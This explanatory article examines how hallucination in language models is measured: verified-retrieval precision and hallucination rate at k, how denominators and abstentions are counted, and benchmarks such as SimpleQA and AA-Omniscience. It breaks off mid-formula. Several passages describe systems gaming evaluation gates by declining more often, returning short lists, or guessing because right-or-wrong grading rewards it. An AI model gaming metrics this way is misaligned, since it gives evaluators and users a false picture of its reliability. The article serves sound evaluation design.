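# Measuring confabulation in language models: verified-retrieval precision and hallucination rate at k, and their use as evaluation gates

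## What is confabulation, and what does it mean to retrieve k items?

A language model confabulates when it presents invented or false content as fact. Most researchers call this hallucination, and the two words mean the same thing here except where a source distinguishes them. The problem is easiest to see when someone asks a model for things that a person could look up, such as references, court cases or the past holders of an office.

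Suppose a student asks a chatbot for ten papers on how sleep loss affects memory. It replies with a numbered list that gives authors, years and journals, and she looks up each paper in a library catalogue. Six of the papers exist and are about sleep loss and memory. Two exist but are about something else, such as snoring in children or the anatomy of the hippocampus. The other two do not exist, but she could not have told this from the list alone, because the journals are real, the named authors do work on sleep, and the titles are plausible.

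The list has k = 10 items, where k is the number of items counted from the top. Verified-retrieval precision at k (VRP@k) is the share of those items that pass a check, and hallucination rate at k (Hall@k) is the share that the check shows to be hallucinated. In a November 2025 preprint, Przemyslaw Chojecki proposes using both as gates, thresholds that a system must meet before an evaluator places it at a higher capability level.

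### A word from the memory clinic

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017), a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, describes the clinical case of Henry, whose memory is poor after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. Asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry believes both answers, so he is not lying. He has filled a gap with whatever was plausible given the rest of what he knows.

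Neurologists have known about confabulation for over a century. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, credits Korsakoff with the first description of the full syndrome and describes his own patients, including a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after a ruptured aneurysm, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. Her false idea came from the habits of her working life, and Schnider reports that confabulations usually have some source in real experience. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, recounts Bonhoeffer's 1901 distinction between spontaneous, dreamlike confabulation and a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Questioning can trigger the second kind, which is the closer parallel to a chatbot asked for ten papers.

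Psychiatrists have argued for calling a language model's fabrications "confabulation" rather than "hallucination", because a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed the term as the more accurate metaphor in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) agree but caution that the likeness is only in observable behaviour. Both a confabulating patient and a model fill gaps with coherent material, but the model has no autobiographical memory to lose and no awareness of what it is doing.

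In the clinical sense, a confabulated claim can be true, but this does not carry over to the scoring of lists. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulated claims by their lack of proper grounds rather than by their falsity, because a person without access to the evidence can still be right by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the theory of memory, likewise argues that the same confabulatory process can produce a true or a false representation. A model could similarly combine a plausible author, title and year and happen to name a paper that exists. Bortolotti's definition would make that a confabulation, but a score based on a library catalogue would count it as a success.

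The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses the term "confabulation". The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among twelve risks. The profile defines it broadly, to include false content that a system presents with confidence, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system produced earlier in the same context. NIST attributes confabulation to the design of the models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so that its output approximates the statistical distribution of its training text, and the resulting sentences can be true or false. NIST also warns about confabulated citations in particular, because a reference that seems to justify a wrong answer can lead people to trust that answer.

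Some machine-learning researchers use the word much more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The term does not cover a model that gives the same wrong answer every time because its training text contained a common misconception. De Boer and colleagues draw a similar distinction and call such a model "simply misinformed", whereas NIST's definition covers both kinds of error.

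### Contradiction, invention and plain error

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, sorts these failures by what the output should be compared with.

An *intrinsic* hallucination is a mismatch with material in the prompt, and an *extrinsic* hallucination is a mismatch with the training data. If a model summarizes a paper that reports on 40 volunteers and writes "60 volunteers", the error is intrinsic, and anyone with the paper can catch it. The student supplied no document, so nothing in her prompt could confirm or refute the two nonexistent papers. They are extrinsic if nothing in the training data supports them either. The boundary is slightly blurred because Bang and colleagues also count a statement as intrinsic when the supplied text merely fails to support it.

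Factual error is a separate category in this scheme, because it is judged against the world or a reference work that stands in for it. An output can therefore be factually wrong without being a hallucination, or the reverse. A model whose training data ends in 2023 may name an official who has since left office. That answer is false but faithful to the training data, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. A model summarising a document that contains a wrong figure may substitute the right one without saying so. The summary is then true, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

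The extrinsic category is hard to test because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that every major model has trained on Wikipedia. They also ask about things that do not exist, so that any description is an invention. For one test they swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, checked databases to make sure that nothing bore the new names, and then asked models to describe, for example, the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The August 2024 version of GPT-4o treated the fictitious thing as real in about 66% of these cases, and Llama-3.1-405B did so in about 11%. Both models are old now, so the figures don't show how current systems perform. They do show that a model can answer confidently when asked about something that doesn't exist, and that models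 of the same period differed greatly in how often they did so.

Checking references in a catalogue tests factuality, because it compares them with the world rather than with the model's training data. For references, the two comparisons will usually give the same result. They would differ if careless human authors had already cited a paper that does not exist. A model that repeated the citation would be faithful to its training data, but a student looking for the paper still could not find it.

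Few evaluators have been this explicit. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people judged hallucinations in machine-generated text. Five studies did not define hallucination. Most compared the output with the input text; only seven checked it against outside knowledge, and in eleven the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had used. The definitions also differed on whether a statement has to contradict the source or merely go beyond it, and on how many types of error to distinguish. Some were very vague, such as a set of instructions that described a perfect score as "no stuff that is not factual". Only six studies showed their annotators examples.

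When a summary adds a true date that the original article left out, one team scores it as a hallucination and another as correct, and both publish a "hallucination rate". Readers therefore have no reason to assume that two published rates measure the same thing. The survey is limited as evidence about lists of references, because 31 of its 64 studies concerned summarisation, where comparison with the input is the natural choice, and only six concerned question answering. The surveyors also read only the 150 papers in which the search terms were most prominent, out of 731 candidates.

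### Retrieval from parameters and retrieval from documents

"Retrieving" ten papers can mean looking them up or generating their titles from what a model learned in training. In a closed-book test, the evaluator turns off search and other tools, so the model has only its parameters, the numerical weights set by training. These weights contain no table of papers to consult. A famous title appears so often in the training text that the model can reproduce it word for word through next-token prediction. A title that appeared only once or twice has less effect on the weights, so next-token prediction produces words typical of such titles instead.

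Bang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and graded the pages by how central they are in the network of links, as a rough proxy for how often their content appears in training data. Among the questions they attempted, most models got a smaller share wrong on the more central pages. Llama-3.1-405B was an exception, with a roughly constant error rate across all levels of centrality.

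With tools switched on, the system sends a query to a database or web search engine, places the text it finds in the model's input, and has the model write an answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model real records to copy from, and the reader may get links to follow. When writing the answer, the model can still misreport a record (an intrinsic hallucination) or add an item from its parameters that no search returned. The same model can therefore score quite differently with search on and off, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which condition applied.

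### Precision and recall at k

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the field behind library catalogues and search engines. An evaluator takes the first k results for a query and counts how many are relevant:

- precision at k = relevant items among the first k, divided by k
- recall at k = relevant items among the first k, divided by all the relevant items in the collection

Suppose the student's six relevant papers are at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of her list of ten, and the catalogue holds 24 relevant papers. Four of the first five papers are relevant, so precision at 5 is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall at 5 is 4/24, or about 0.17. Over the whole list, precision at 10 is 0.6 and recall at 10 is 6/24, or 0.25. As k increases, recall can only rise or stay level, while precision can rise or fall and tends to fall if the best items come first.

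Measuring recall requires the total number of correct items, which nobody knows for an open request to a chatbot. But if precision is the only measure, short answers have an advantage, because a model can score 1.0 at k = 1 by returning one safe item. In their tests of long answers, Bang and colleagues therefore set a target of 32 supported claims and measure recall against it.

Evaluators devised these measures for systems that select from existing items. A search engine keeps an index of documents it has already collected, scores them against the query, and returns links to the best matches. A link may be dead by the time someone clicks on it, and the page may be full of falsehoods, but an engine that can only point to entries in its index cannot return a document that never existed. The evaluator therefore only needs to judge whether each result is relevant.

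A generating model writes out the name of a paper token by token, and in closed-book use no step ties the finished string to an entry in any index. The evaluator now has to ask whether the item exists before asking whether it is relevant. Precision at k merges the two answers, as three lists of ten show:

| List | Real and relevant | Real but irrelevant | Non-existent | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
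| Search engine | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The student's chatbot | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| A worse chatbot | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |

The three lists are not equally good. The student can rule out an irrelevant paper after a minute with its abstract. She could search for a non-existent paper indefinitely, because failing to find it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If she gives up checking, she may include it in her own bibliography, and the next reader will assume it is real. Either paper counts as one miss out of ten in the precision score, so an evaluator has to count invented papers separately to tell the lists apart.

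## How are verified-retrieval precision and hallucination rate at k defined?

Chojecki's formulas calculate precision and define the hallucination rate as 1 minus that precision, without counting invented items separately. An evaluator can count inventions directly, but must then decide what to divide by, how to treat short lists and doubtful items, and whether the unit is an item, a claim or a whole answer. Depending on these choices, the same three answers can have a hallucination rate of 13% or 67%.

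### The formulas in the preprint

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, defines both metrics for a test of n queries. The system returns its top k items for each query, and each item either passes verification or fails it:

- VRP@k = (1/n) Σₜ (1/k) Σⱼ yₜⱼ
- Hall@k = 1 − VRP@k

Here t numbers the queries from 1 to n, and j numbers the positions in a list from 1 to k. The value yₜⱼ is 1 if the item at position j for query t passes, and 0 if it fails. The inner sum counts the passes in one list, and dividing by k turns that count into the list's precision. The outer sum, divided by n, averages the precision over all the queries. (The preprint calls the queries "scored items", which is confusing because it also calls the results "retrieved items".)

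For the student's list, n is 1 and k is 10, so six passes give a VRP@10 of 0.6 and a Hall@10 of 0.4. The search engine with the same precision also gets a Hall@10 of 0.4, although none of its results were invented.

The formulas weight every query equally, however hard it is, and every position in the list equally, so an invented paper counts the same at the top as at the bottom. A reference with the right title but the wrong year gets no partial credit.

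Chojecki doesn't set a value for k or say what an item must do to pass. It might have to exist, answer the query, have a supporting citation, or all three. He also doesn't say who verifies the items, what happens when a system returns fewer than k, or how to count an item that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. Unless the checker rejects duplicates, a system could score 1.0 by returning the same paper ten times, as long as that paper passes.

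Some of this is deliberate, since the preprint is a specification with no released tasks and no results from real systems. Under its checklist, whoever runs the test should publish the exact items and scoring. The preprint also proposes a human-judged track for subtle cases, with a rubric and a published measure of agreement between the judges.

Because Hall@k is defined by subtraction, it does not distinguish between picking the wrong record and making something up. Chojecki suggests feeding a system new facts and testing one day and seven days later whether it can retrieve them, with "adversarial distractors" (wrong items that look right) mixed in. Returning a distractor and inventing a fact would both score 0 and raise Hall@k by the same amount.

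Chojecki's one numerical example has the same limitation. An agent builds a new search index, and its VRP@k on a held-out set of test queries rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while an unchanged control system goes from 0.78 to 0.80. He credits the agent with the difference between the two gains, 0.04. By subtraction, the agent's Hall@k has fallen from 0.22 to 0.16, but this could mean either that it invents less or just that it returns fewer irrelevant records.

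### When the two rates separate

Hall@k is more informative as a direct count of the items that a check shows to be hallucinated. Each of the k positions then holds a verified item, a hallucinated item, or neither. The "neither" group includes real but irrelevant items, unresolved items and positions that the system left empty. The three shares add up to 1, so

Hall@k = 1 − VRP@k − (share that is neither).

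Chojecki's identity is the special case in which the last term is zero. Otherwise, VRP@k gives only an upper bound on Hall@k. If VRP@10 is 0.6, Hall@10 can be anything from 0 to 0.4. It is 0 for the search engine and 0.2 for the student's chatbot.

The default thresholds in the preprint make more sense if verified and invented items are counted separately. Chojecki requires a VRP@k of at least 0.85 and a Hall@k of at most 0.05. If Hall@k is 1 − VRP@k, the Hall@k limit already requires a precision of at least 0.95, which makes the 0.85 threshold redundant. With separate counts, each threshold can affect the result. A list of 20 with 17 verified items, one invention and two irrelevant items would just meet both. Perhaps Chojecki had something like this in mind, but it isn't the formula he prints.

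Other researchers report the shares separately. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) tests models on whether a text matches an image, allowing the answers "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain". It reports a hallucination rate for wrong answers, an accuracy for right ones and an "uncertain tendency" for the rest. There the model is unsure, whereas an unresolved item is one the checker is unsure about. In both cases, a lower hallucination rate need not mean a higher accuracy, because the uncertain or unresolved share may have grown instead.

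*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses narrower definitions. Its fabrication rate covers only questions about entities that do not exist, and its hallucination measures exclude mistakes in combining facts from several documents, which it classifies as synthesis failures. In the shortest of three document sets, the model GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing and scored 94.7% on faithfulness, a broader measure that also includes questions with answers in the documents. That test set was small, so the zero is weak evidence about the model. The fabrication rate cannot be calculated by subtracting faithfulness from 100%, which here would give 5.3% instead of the recorded zero.

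### Three queries with k = 5

Suppose an evaluator sends a system three queries and asks for five items each time.

| Query | Verified | Fabricated | Unresolved | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The evaluator requested fifteen items across three queries and received twelve, of which nine passed and two were invented. Dividing by the fifteen items requested gives a VRP@5 of 0.60 and a Hall@5 of 0.13. Dividing by the twelve returned gives 0.75 and 0.17. A third option is to calculate both rates for each query, using the items returned, and then average them across queries. This gives a precision of 0.80 (the average of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0) and a hallucination rate of 0.13 (the average of 0.2, 0.2 and 0).

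| Method | VRP@5 | Hall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chojecki's formulas, with 0 for unresolved and missing items | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Separate counts, divided by k | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Separate counts, divided by items returned, pooled | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Separate counts, divided by items returned, averaged by query | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Unresolved item dropped, divided by the remaining items, pooled | 0.82 | 0.18 |

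Query C accounts for most of the disagreement. Its precision is 0.4, the worst of the three, if the evaluator divides by k, and 1.0, the best of the three, if they divide by the number of items returned. Both figures are defensible, since the answer is three references short for someone who needs five but adequate for someone who only wants to avoid invented references. The 0.40 in the first row is harder to defend. The preprint has no rule for short lists, but its formula requires five values of y for query C, and 0 is the obvious value for an empty position. That gives C a Hall@5 of 0.6, the highest of the three, although it is the only answer without a fabrication.

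Dividing by items returned favours answers with fewer items. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports this effect for single questions. A method called knowledge probing substantially raised precision, but models using it often attempted fewer than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA. Evaluators who use this denominator should therefore also publish coverage, which is 12/15, or 0.8, in the example.

A pooled rate gives every item the same weight, so long answers count for more, while an average by query gives every query the same weight. For example, if one of ten queries returns 50 items, half of them invented, and the other nine return two genuine items each, the pooled rate is 25/68, or 37%, but the average by query is 5%. The 37% matters to someone cleaning up a database filled by this system, while the 5% is the share of invented items to expect, on average, in the answer to a single query. If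 the evaluator divides by k, the two methods always agree because every query has the same denominator, which is a good reason to prefer k where a fixed number of items makes sense.

Precision also can't be averaged over queries when a system returns nothing for one of them, because its precision for that query is 0/0, which is undefined. In *ACR*, Thai, Ardulov and colleagues (2024) report this kind of problem with a benchmark in which systems search the records of 1,436 oncology patients for those who meet a set of criteria. They average by query (a "macro" average) when at least ten patients qualify. When only one to nine qualify, they pool the results across queries (a "micro" average), because systems often find none of the qualifying patients, which makes the scores for single queries zero or undefined.

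With k as the denominator, query B has a precision of 0.67 and a hallucination rate of 0.13 if its unresolved item is genuine and relevant, or 0.60 and 0.20 if the item is invented. Readers can work out both extremes if the evaluator publishes the number of unresolved items. Dropping the item, as in the last row of the table, amounts to assuming that unresolved items are genuine about as often as resolved ones. That assumption is doubtful for references, because an invented paper is more likely than a real one to stay unresolved.

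### Items, claims and whole answers

In the example, two of the three answers contain a fabrication, so the rate per answer is 67%, while the rate per item is 13% or 17%. A finer unit can lower the rate further. Suppose a chatbot returns ten references in one answer, each with an author, title, journal and year, and gets only the year wrong in four of them. The error rate per claim is 10%, because four of the 40 claims are false. The rate per reference is 40% if a wrong year disqualifies a reference, or 0% if the paper only has to be findable. The rate per answer is 100%, because the one answer contains an error.

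Counting claims requires a rule for dividing text into claims. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a fixed list of attributes to check descriptions of homes for sale. GPT-4o extracts these attributes from each description, including the price, living area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms, and records whether the description mentions each one. The number of attributes mentioned determines the denominator, so a description with the wrong number of bathrooms has one false claim in four if it mentions all four attributes, but one in two if it mentions only the bathrooms and the price. Free text about sleep research has no such list, and two evaluators could easily divide the same sentence into different numbers of claims.

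For an agent, a system that acts in a series of steps, the unit can be a decision. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives models snapshots of an agent's situation and reports the share in which the model's next action is a clear hallucination. Its researchers chose decision points where hallucinations are likely, so the result is useful for comparing models but would overstate how often an agent hallucinates over all the steps of an ordinary task.

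### The chance of at least one fabrication

A user who plans to rely on a whole list may care most about whether it contains any invention at all. Let h be the chance that a given item is an invention. The item is then free of invention with probability 1 − h. If the items are independent, all k are free of invention with probability (1 − h)^k, so

chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − h)^k.

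A system that only just meets Chojecki's limit of h = 0.05 could put at least one invented item in about 40% of its ten-item lists (1 − 0.95^10). At the same rate, the figure would be 23% for lists of five and 64% for lists of twenty. For 95% of ten-item lists to be free of inventions, h would need to be about 0.005.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and probably wrong for language models. A model generates each item based partly on the earlier ones, so one invented reference may lead to others like it. Reliability also varies by topic. The student's chatbot may be accurate about the famous papers on sleep and memory but very unreliable about research on sleep in lighthouse keepers.

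Suppose that a model never invents anything on 90% of queries, and that on the other 10% each item has a 50% chance of being an invention. The average h is still 0.05. But nearly all lists of ten from that 10% of queries will contain an invention, and no other lists will, so the chance of at least one invention in a list is about 10% instead of 40%. Variation in difficulty between queries always lowers this chance if the average h stays the same and the items within each list are independent.

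For an average h of 0.05 over lists of ten, the share of lists containing at least one invention can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if every list is either entirely genuine or entirely invented, and k × h, or 50%, if no list contains more than one invention. The upper limit is plausible. For example, a model that reliably produces nine genuine items and invents a tenth to fill the list has an h of 0.1, yet every one of its lists contains an invention.

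*Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024) gives some idea of how strong the clustering can be. The study collected six answers to each query and counted the hallucinated ones. The table compares its results with what would be expected if hallucinations occurred independently across answers.

| Question set | Hallucinated answers | Queries with at least one | Prediction under independence |
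|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 12.8% | 31.0% | 56% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.5% | 60.2% | 96% |

On TruthfulQA, all six answers were hallucinated for 23.9% of queries. If hallucinations were independent, the figure would be about 0.5%. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it every time would produce this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because six answers to one question differ from six items in one list, and the models are old. But it suggests that the formula's estimate can be far off, and usually too high. An evaluator who has the individual lists doesn't need the formula and can count how many lists contain an invention.

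### Patient cohorts and copied phrases

Two benchmarks have hallucination measures for retrieved items that resemble Hall@k, but they treat a real but wrong item in opposite ways.

Thai and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Their systems choose patients from a database, so none of the retrieved patients is an invention. A hallucination, in their usage, is a false positive (FP), a patient whom the system includes although he or she does not meet the criteria. They divide the number of false positives by the number of patients who do qualify, which is the sum of those the system found (true positives, TP) and those it missed (false negatives, FN):

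hallucination ratio = FP / (TP + FN).

The result is a ratio that can exceed 1. Thai and colleagues prefer it to precision because it reflects what users will tolerate. Someone who asks for all breast cancer patients expects some wrong matches, while someone who asks for a rare combination of mutation and treatment expects very few. If a system returns five right patients and five wrong ones, its precision is 0.5 whatever the query, but its hallucination ratio is 1.0 if five patients qualify and 0.1 if fifty do.

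The system with a ratio of 0.1 missed 45 patients, which shows a weakness in the measure. If P is precision and R is recall, the hallucination ratio equals R × (1 − P)/P. At a given precision, a system that finds fewer of the right patients therefore gets a lower, and so better, ratio. For this reason, the ratio should be reported with recall.

For queries with one to nine qualifying patients, the same expression applied to the pooled results in *ACR* gives about 68 wrong patients per qualifying patient for a system that only matches text passages to the query. The ratio falls to about 2.3 when GPT-4 reads the passages and decides, and to about 0.85 for Hypercube, a commercial product that combines language models with symbolic reasoning. The shares of wrong patients among those returned are much closer together, at 99%, 82% and 67%. The comparison needs some caution because the reference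 answers came from running Hypercube's own query engine on facts that experts had extracted by hand, though medical experts who checked 1,000 of these answers agreed with all of them.

The ratio is undefined when no patient qualifies, which was the case for 42 of the 113 queries. For these, Thai and colleagues count the patients returned in error. Hypercube returned one such patient on each of two queries, and the system with GPT-4 returned many more. The correct answer to these queries is an empty list, but its VRP@k is 0 if the denominator is k and undefined (0/0) if the denominator is the number of items returned.

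The ratio is as hard to compute as recall when a chatbot is asked for references, because the denominator of both is the number of right answers, which is unknown.

In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) give a model a transcript of speech and ask it to copy out the exact phrases that express emotion. They define the hallucination rate as the share of returned phrases that do not appear in the transcript, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. A phrase that is in the transcript but is the wrong answer therefore does not count as a hallucination. The highest rates on single sentences were 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B, all small models.

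When a model returns a phrase that is in the transcript but expresses no emotion, its accuracy falls and its hallucination rate stays the same. Models often made this error, marking emotional phrases in up to half of the neutral sentences in five-sentence passages. A model can therefore have a hallucination rate near zero even when many of the phrases it returns are wrong, so the rate is not 1 minus precision.

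The check is easy to run because a program only has to compare two strings and needs no knowledge of the world. It is also strict. If the speaker said "I was so so happy" and the model returns "I was so happy", the phrase counts as hallucinated. In a second version of the task, the model has to reproduce the whole passage with markers around the emotional phrases. Sampath and colleagues give a score of zero for any hallucination in this version, so a model that alters a single word gets no credit for the phrases it marked correctly.

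## How should a refusal to answer be counted?

A system that declines to answer invents nothing, but it also supplies no information. If an evaluator scores the refusal as a failure, the system does better by guessing, but if the evaluator ignores it, the system can improve its score by answering less. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with single questions, where k is 1, and most of the reasoning carries over to lists.

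### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how its writers made the questions hard: they kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Every question is meant to have a single indisputable answer. A language model compares each response with that reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

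- *correct*: the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it
- *incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges
- *not attempted*: the response does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it

One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded "incorrect", while one that tells the user to search the internet is graded "not attempted". Vague answers also count as "not attempted". If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted, so a model can avoid an error by being vague, without admitting that it doesn't know.

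Later work still uses SimpleQA's grades, although the benchmark is two years old and its answer key contains some errors. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) adopts both the grades and the metrics. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses the same three grades, with an explicit instruction to the grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect.

### Three rates with one name

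If a model answers 38 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines the other 58, its hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator divides the 4 errors by. Researchers have published three versions of the rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, which gives 4/100, or 4%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, leaves abstentions out of the denominator, which gives 4/42, or 9.5%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on professional subjects, divide by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 4/62, or 6.5%. The model passes a 5% limit under the first definition and fails it under the other two.

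The AA-Omniscience formula is

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. The page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula. A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. These answers increase the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the rate.

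The first rate estimates how often someone who asks a question will get a false answer. The second estimates how often an answer is false once the model has given one. The third describes what the model does when it doesn't know, although lucky guesses escape it because they count as correct. Three models with four errors each show how far apart the rates can be:

| Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Errors / all questions | Errors / attempted | Errors / not correct |
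|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4 | 58 | 4% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 4% | 4.3% | 40% |
| 0 | 4 | 96 | 4% | 100% | 4% |

The second model has by far the worst rate under the AA-Omniscience definition, because it fails on only ten questions and guesses on four of them. Most people would still choose it. The third model never answers correctly but passes a 5% limit under two of the three definitions.

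The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of real models too. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. Haiku has the lower hallucination rate if the denominator is all questions (20% against 48%) or the questions not answered correctly (21% against 84%), but the higher rate if it is the questions attempted (79% against 53%).

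For a list, the first definition means dividing the number of invented items by k, and the second means dividing it by the number of items returned. The third would be the share of unverified positions that hold an invented item. In the first section's example, four of the student's chatbot's ten positions were unverified and two of those held invented papers, so its rate would be 50%. The search engine with the same precision would get 0%.

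For a gate, the error rate among attempted answers is the safest of the three, because a system can't dilute it with refusals. Evaluators should still publish all the counts so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### A perfect score for silence

A system that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% under the first and third definitions. Its rate is undefined under the second, though a careless evaluator might record it as zero.

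Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their main score, the Omniscience Index, which is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), where c is the number of correct answers. A model that never answers gets 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. They regard this case as rare in practice, since every model but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the exception attempted 42%. This is reasonable for a ranking of general-purpose models, whose developers want them to be useful, but less reassuring for a gate, because a developer who needs to get under a limit can tune a system to decline more often.

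A system can also exploit this by returning a short list. If asked for ten papers on sleep and memory, it could return only the two most famous ones. Its Hall@10, as a direct count of invented papers, would then be 0. Its precision would also be perfect if the evaluator divides by the number of items returned, as with query C in the previous section. It would fail Chojecki's minimum for VRP@k only if the evaluator divides by k instead.

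His printed formula, which in effect counts empty positions as hallucinations, would stop it as well, but it would also encourage the invention that the metric is meant to discourage. The system cannot score worse by filling the eight empty positions with guesses, and it scores better if even one guess is right.

### Coverage floors, recall and error curves

The simplest remedy is a coverage floor, a minimum share of questions that the system must answer. With a floor of 60%, the model that declined 58 of 100 questions would fail whatever its error rate. A separate limit on errors would catch a system that reached the floor by guessing. The floor should apply only to questions that have an answer, which would exclude the queries in the cancer-patient benchmark for which no patient qualified.

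A recall requirement is stricter, because only correct answers count toward it. Wei and colleagues report the percentage of all questions that a model answered correctly, which resembles recall, and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly, which resembles precision. For the model with 38 right answers, these are 38% and 90.5%. A gate can set a minimum for each.

Combining them into one number brings back the incentive to guess. Wei and colleagues calculate an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two shares. With n for the questions not attempted, it simplifies to

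F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

A model can raise its expected F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above half its current F-score, which is c / (2c + 2i + n). This threshold is lower than the 50% they cite because each extra attempt adds only 1 to the denominator, whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. The model in the example has an F-score of 0.54, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 27% chance of being right.

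A weighted average has a similar problem. In November 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to Raschka, who tracks the index's composition. A model that refused every question would lose the 10% but keep the full 5%. This matters little in a broad index, but a gate needs a separate threshold for each quantity.

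A curve of error against coverage gives more information than any single threshold. The evaluator ranks a system's answers by confidence, accepts the most confident ones, and calculates the share of errors among them. Repeating this for larger shares of the answers produces the curve. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and the answers ranked fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth by confidence are wrong. Its error rate is 0% at 40% coverage, 20% at 50%, 14% at 70% and 40% at full coverage. Someone who can tolerate 15% errors could use this system for about 70% of the questions.

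*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, keeping the same number of high-confidence answers from each, so that no method can look better just by answering fewer questions.

A declined question leaves no answer to rank, so *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for a forced best guess after every abstention. The guesses can also be used to check whether the model declined the right questions. Suppose that 8 of the 58 forced guesses are right and 50 are wrong. The model then withheld 50 of its 54 potential errors (93%) and gave 38 of its 46 potential right answers (83%). If 30 of the guesses had been right instead, the three hallucination rates would be the same, but the model would have given only 38 of its 68 potential right answers (56%), which is much too cautious.

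Lists can provide a similar curve without forced guesses. If a system puts the items it is most confident about first, Hall@1 through Hall@k show how quickly errors build up down the list.

### Charging for errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading helps hallucination persist. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so it beats abstaining. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that knows the same things but admits uncertainty. Developers end up favouring guessers because they choose between models and training methods partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.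 Chojecki's printed formula also grades each position in a list as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt and charging t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

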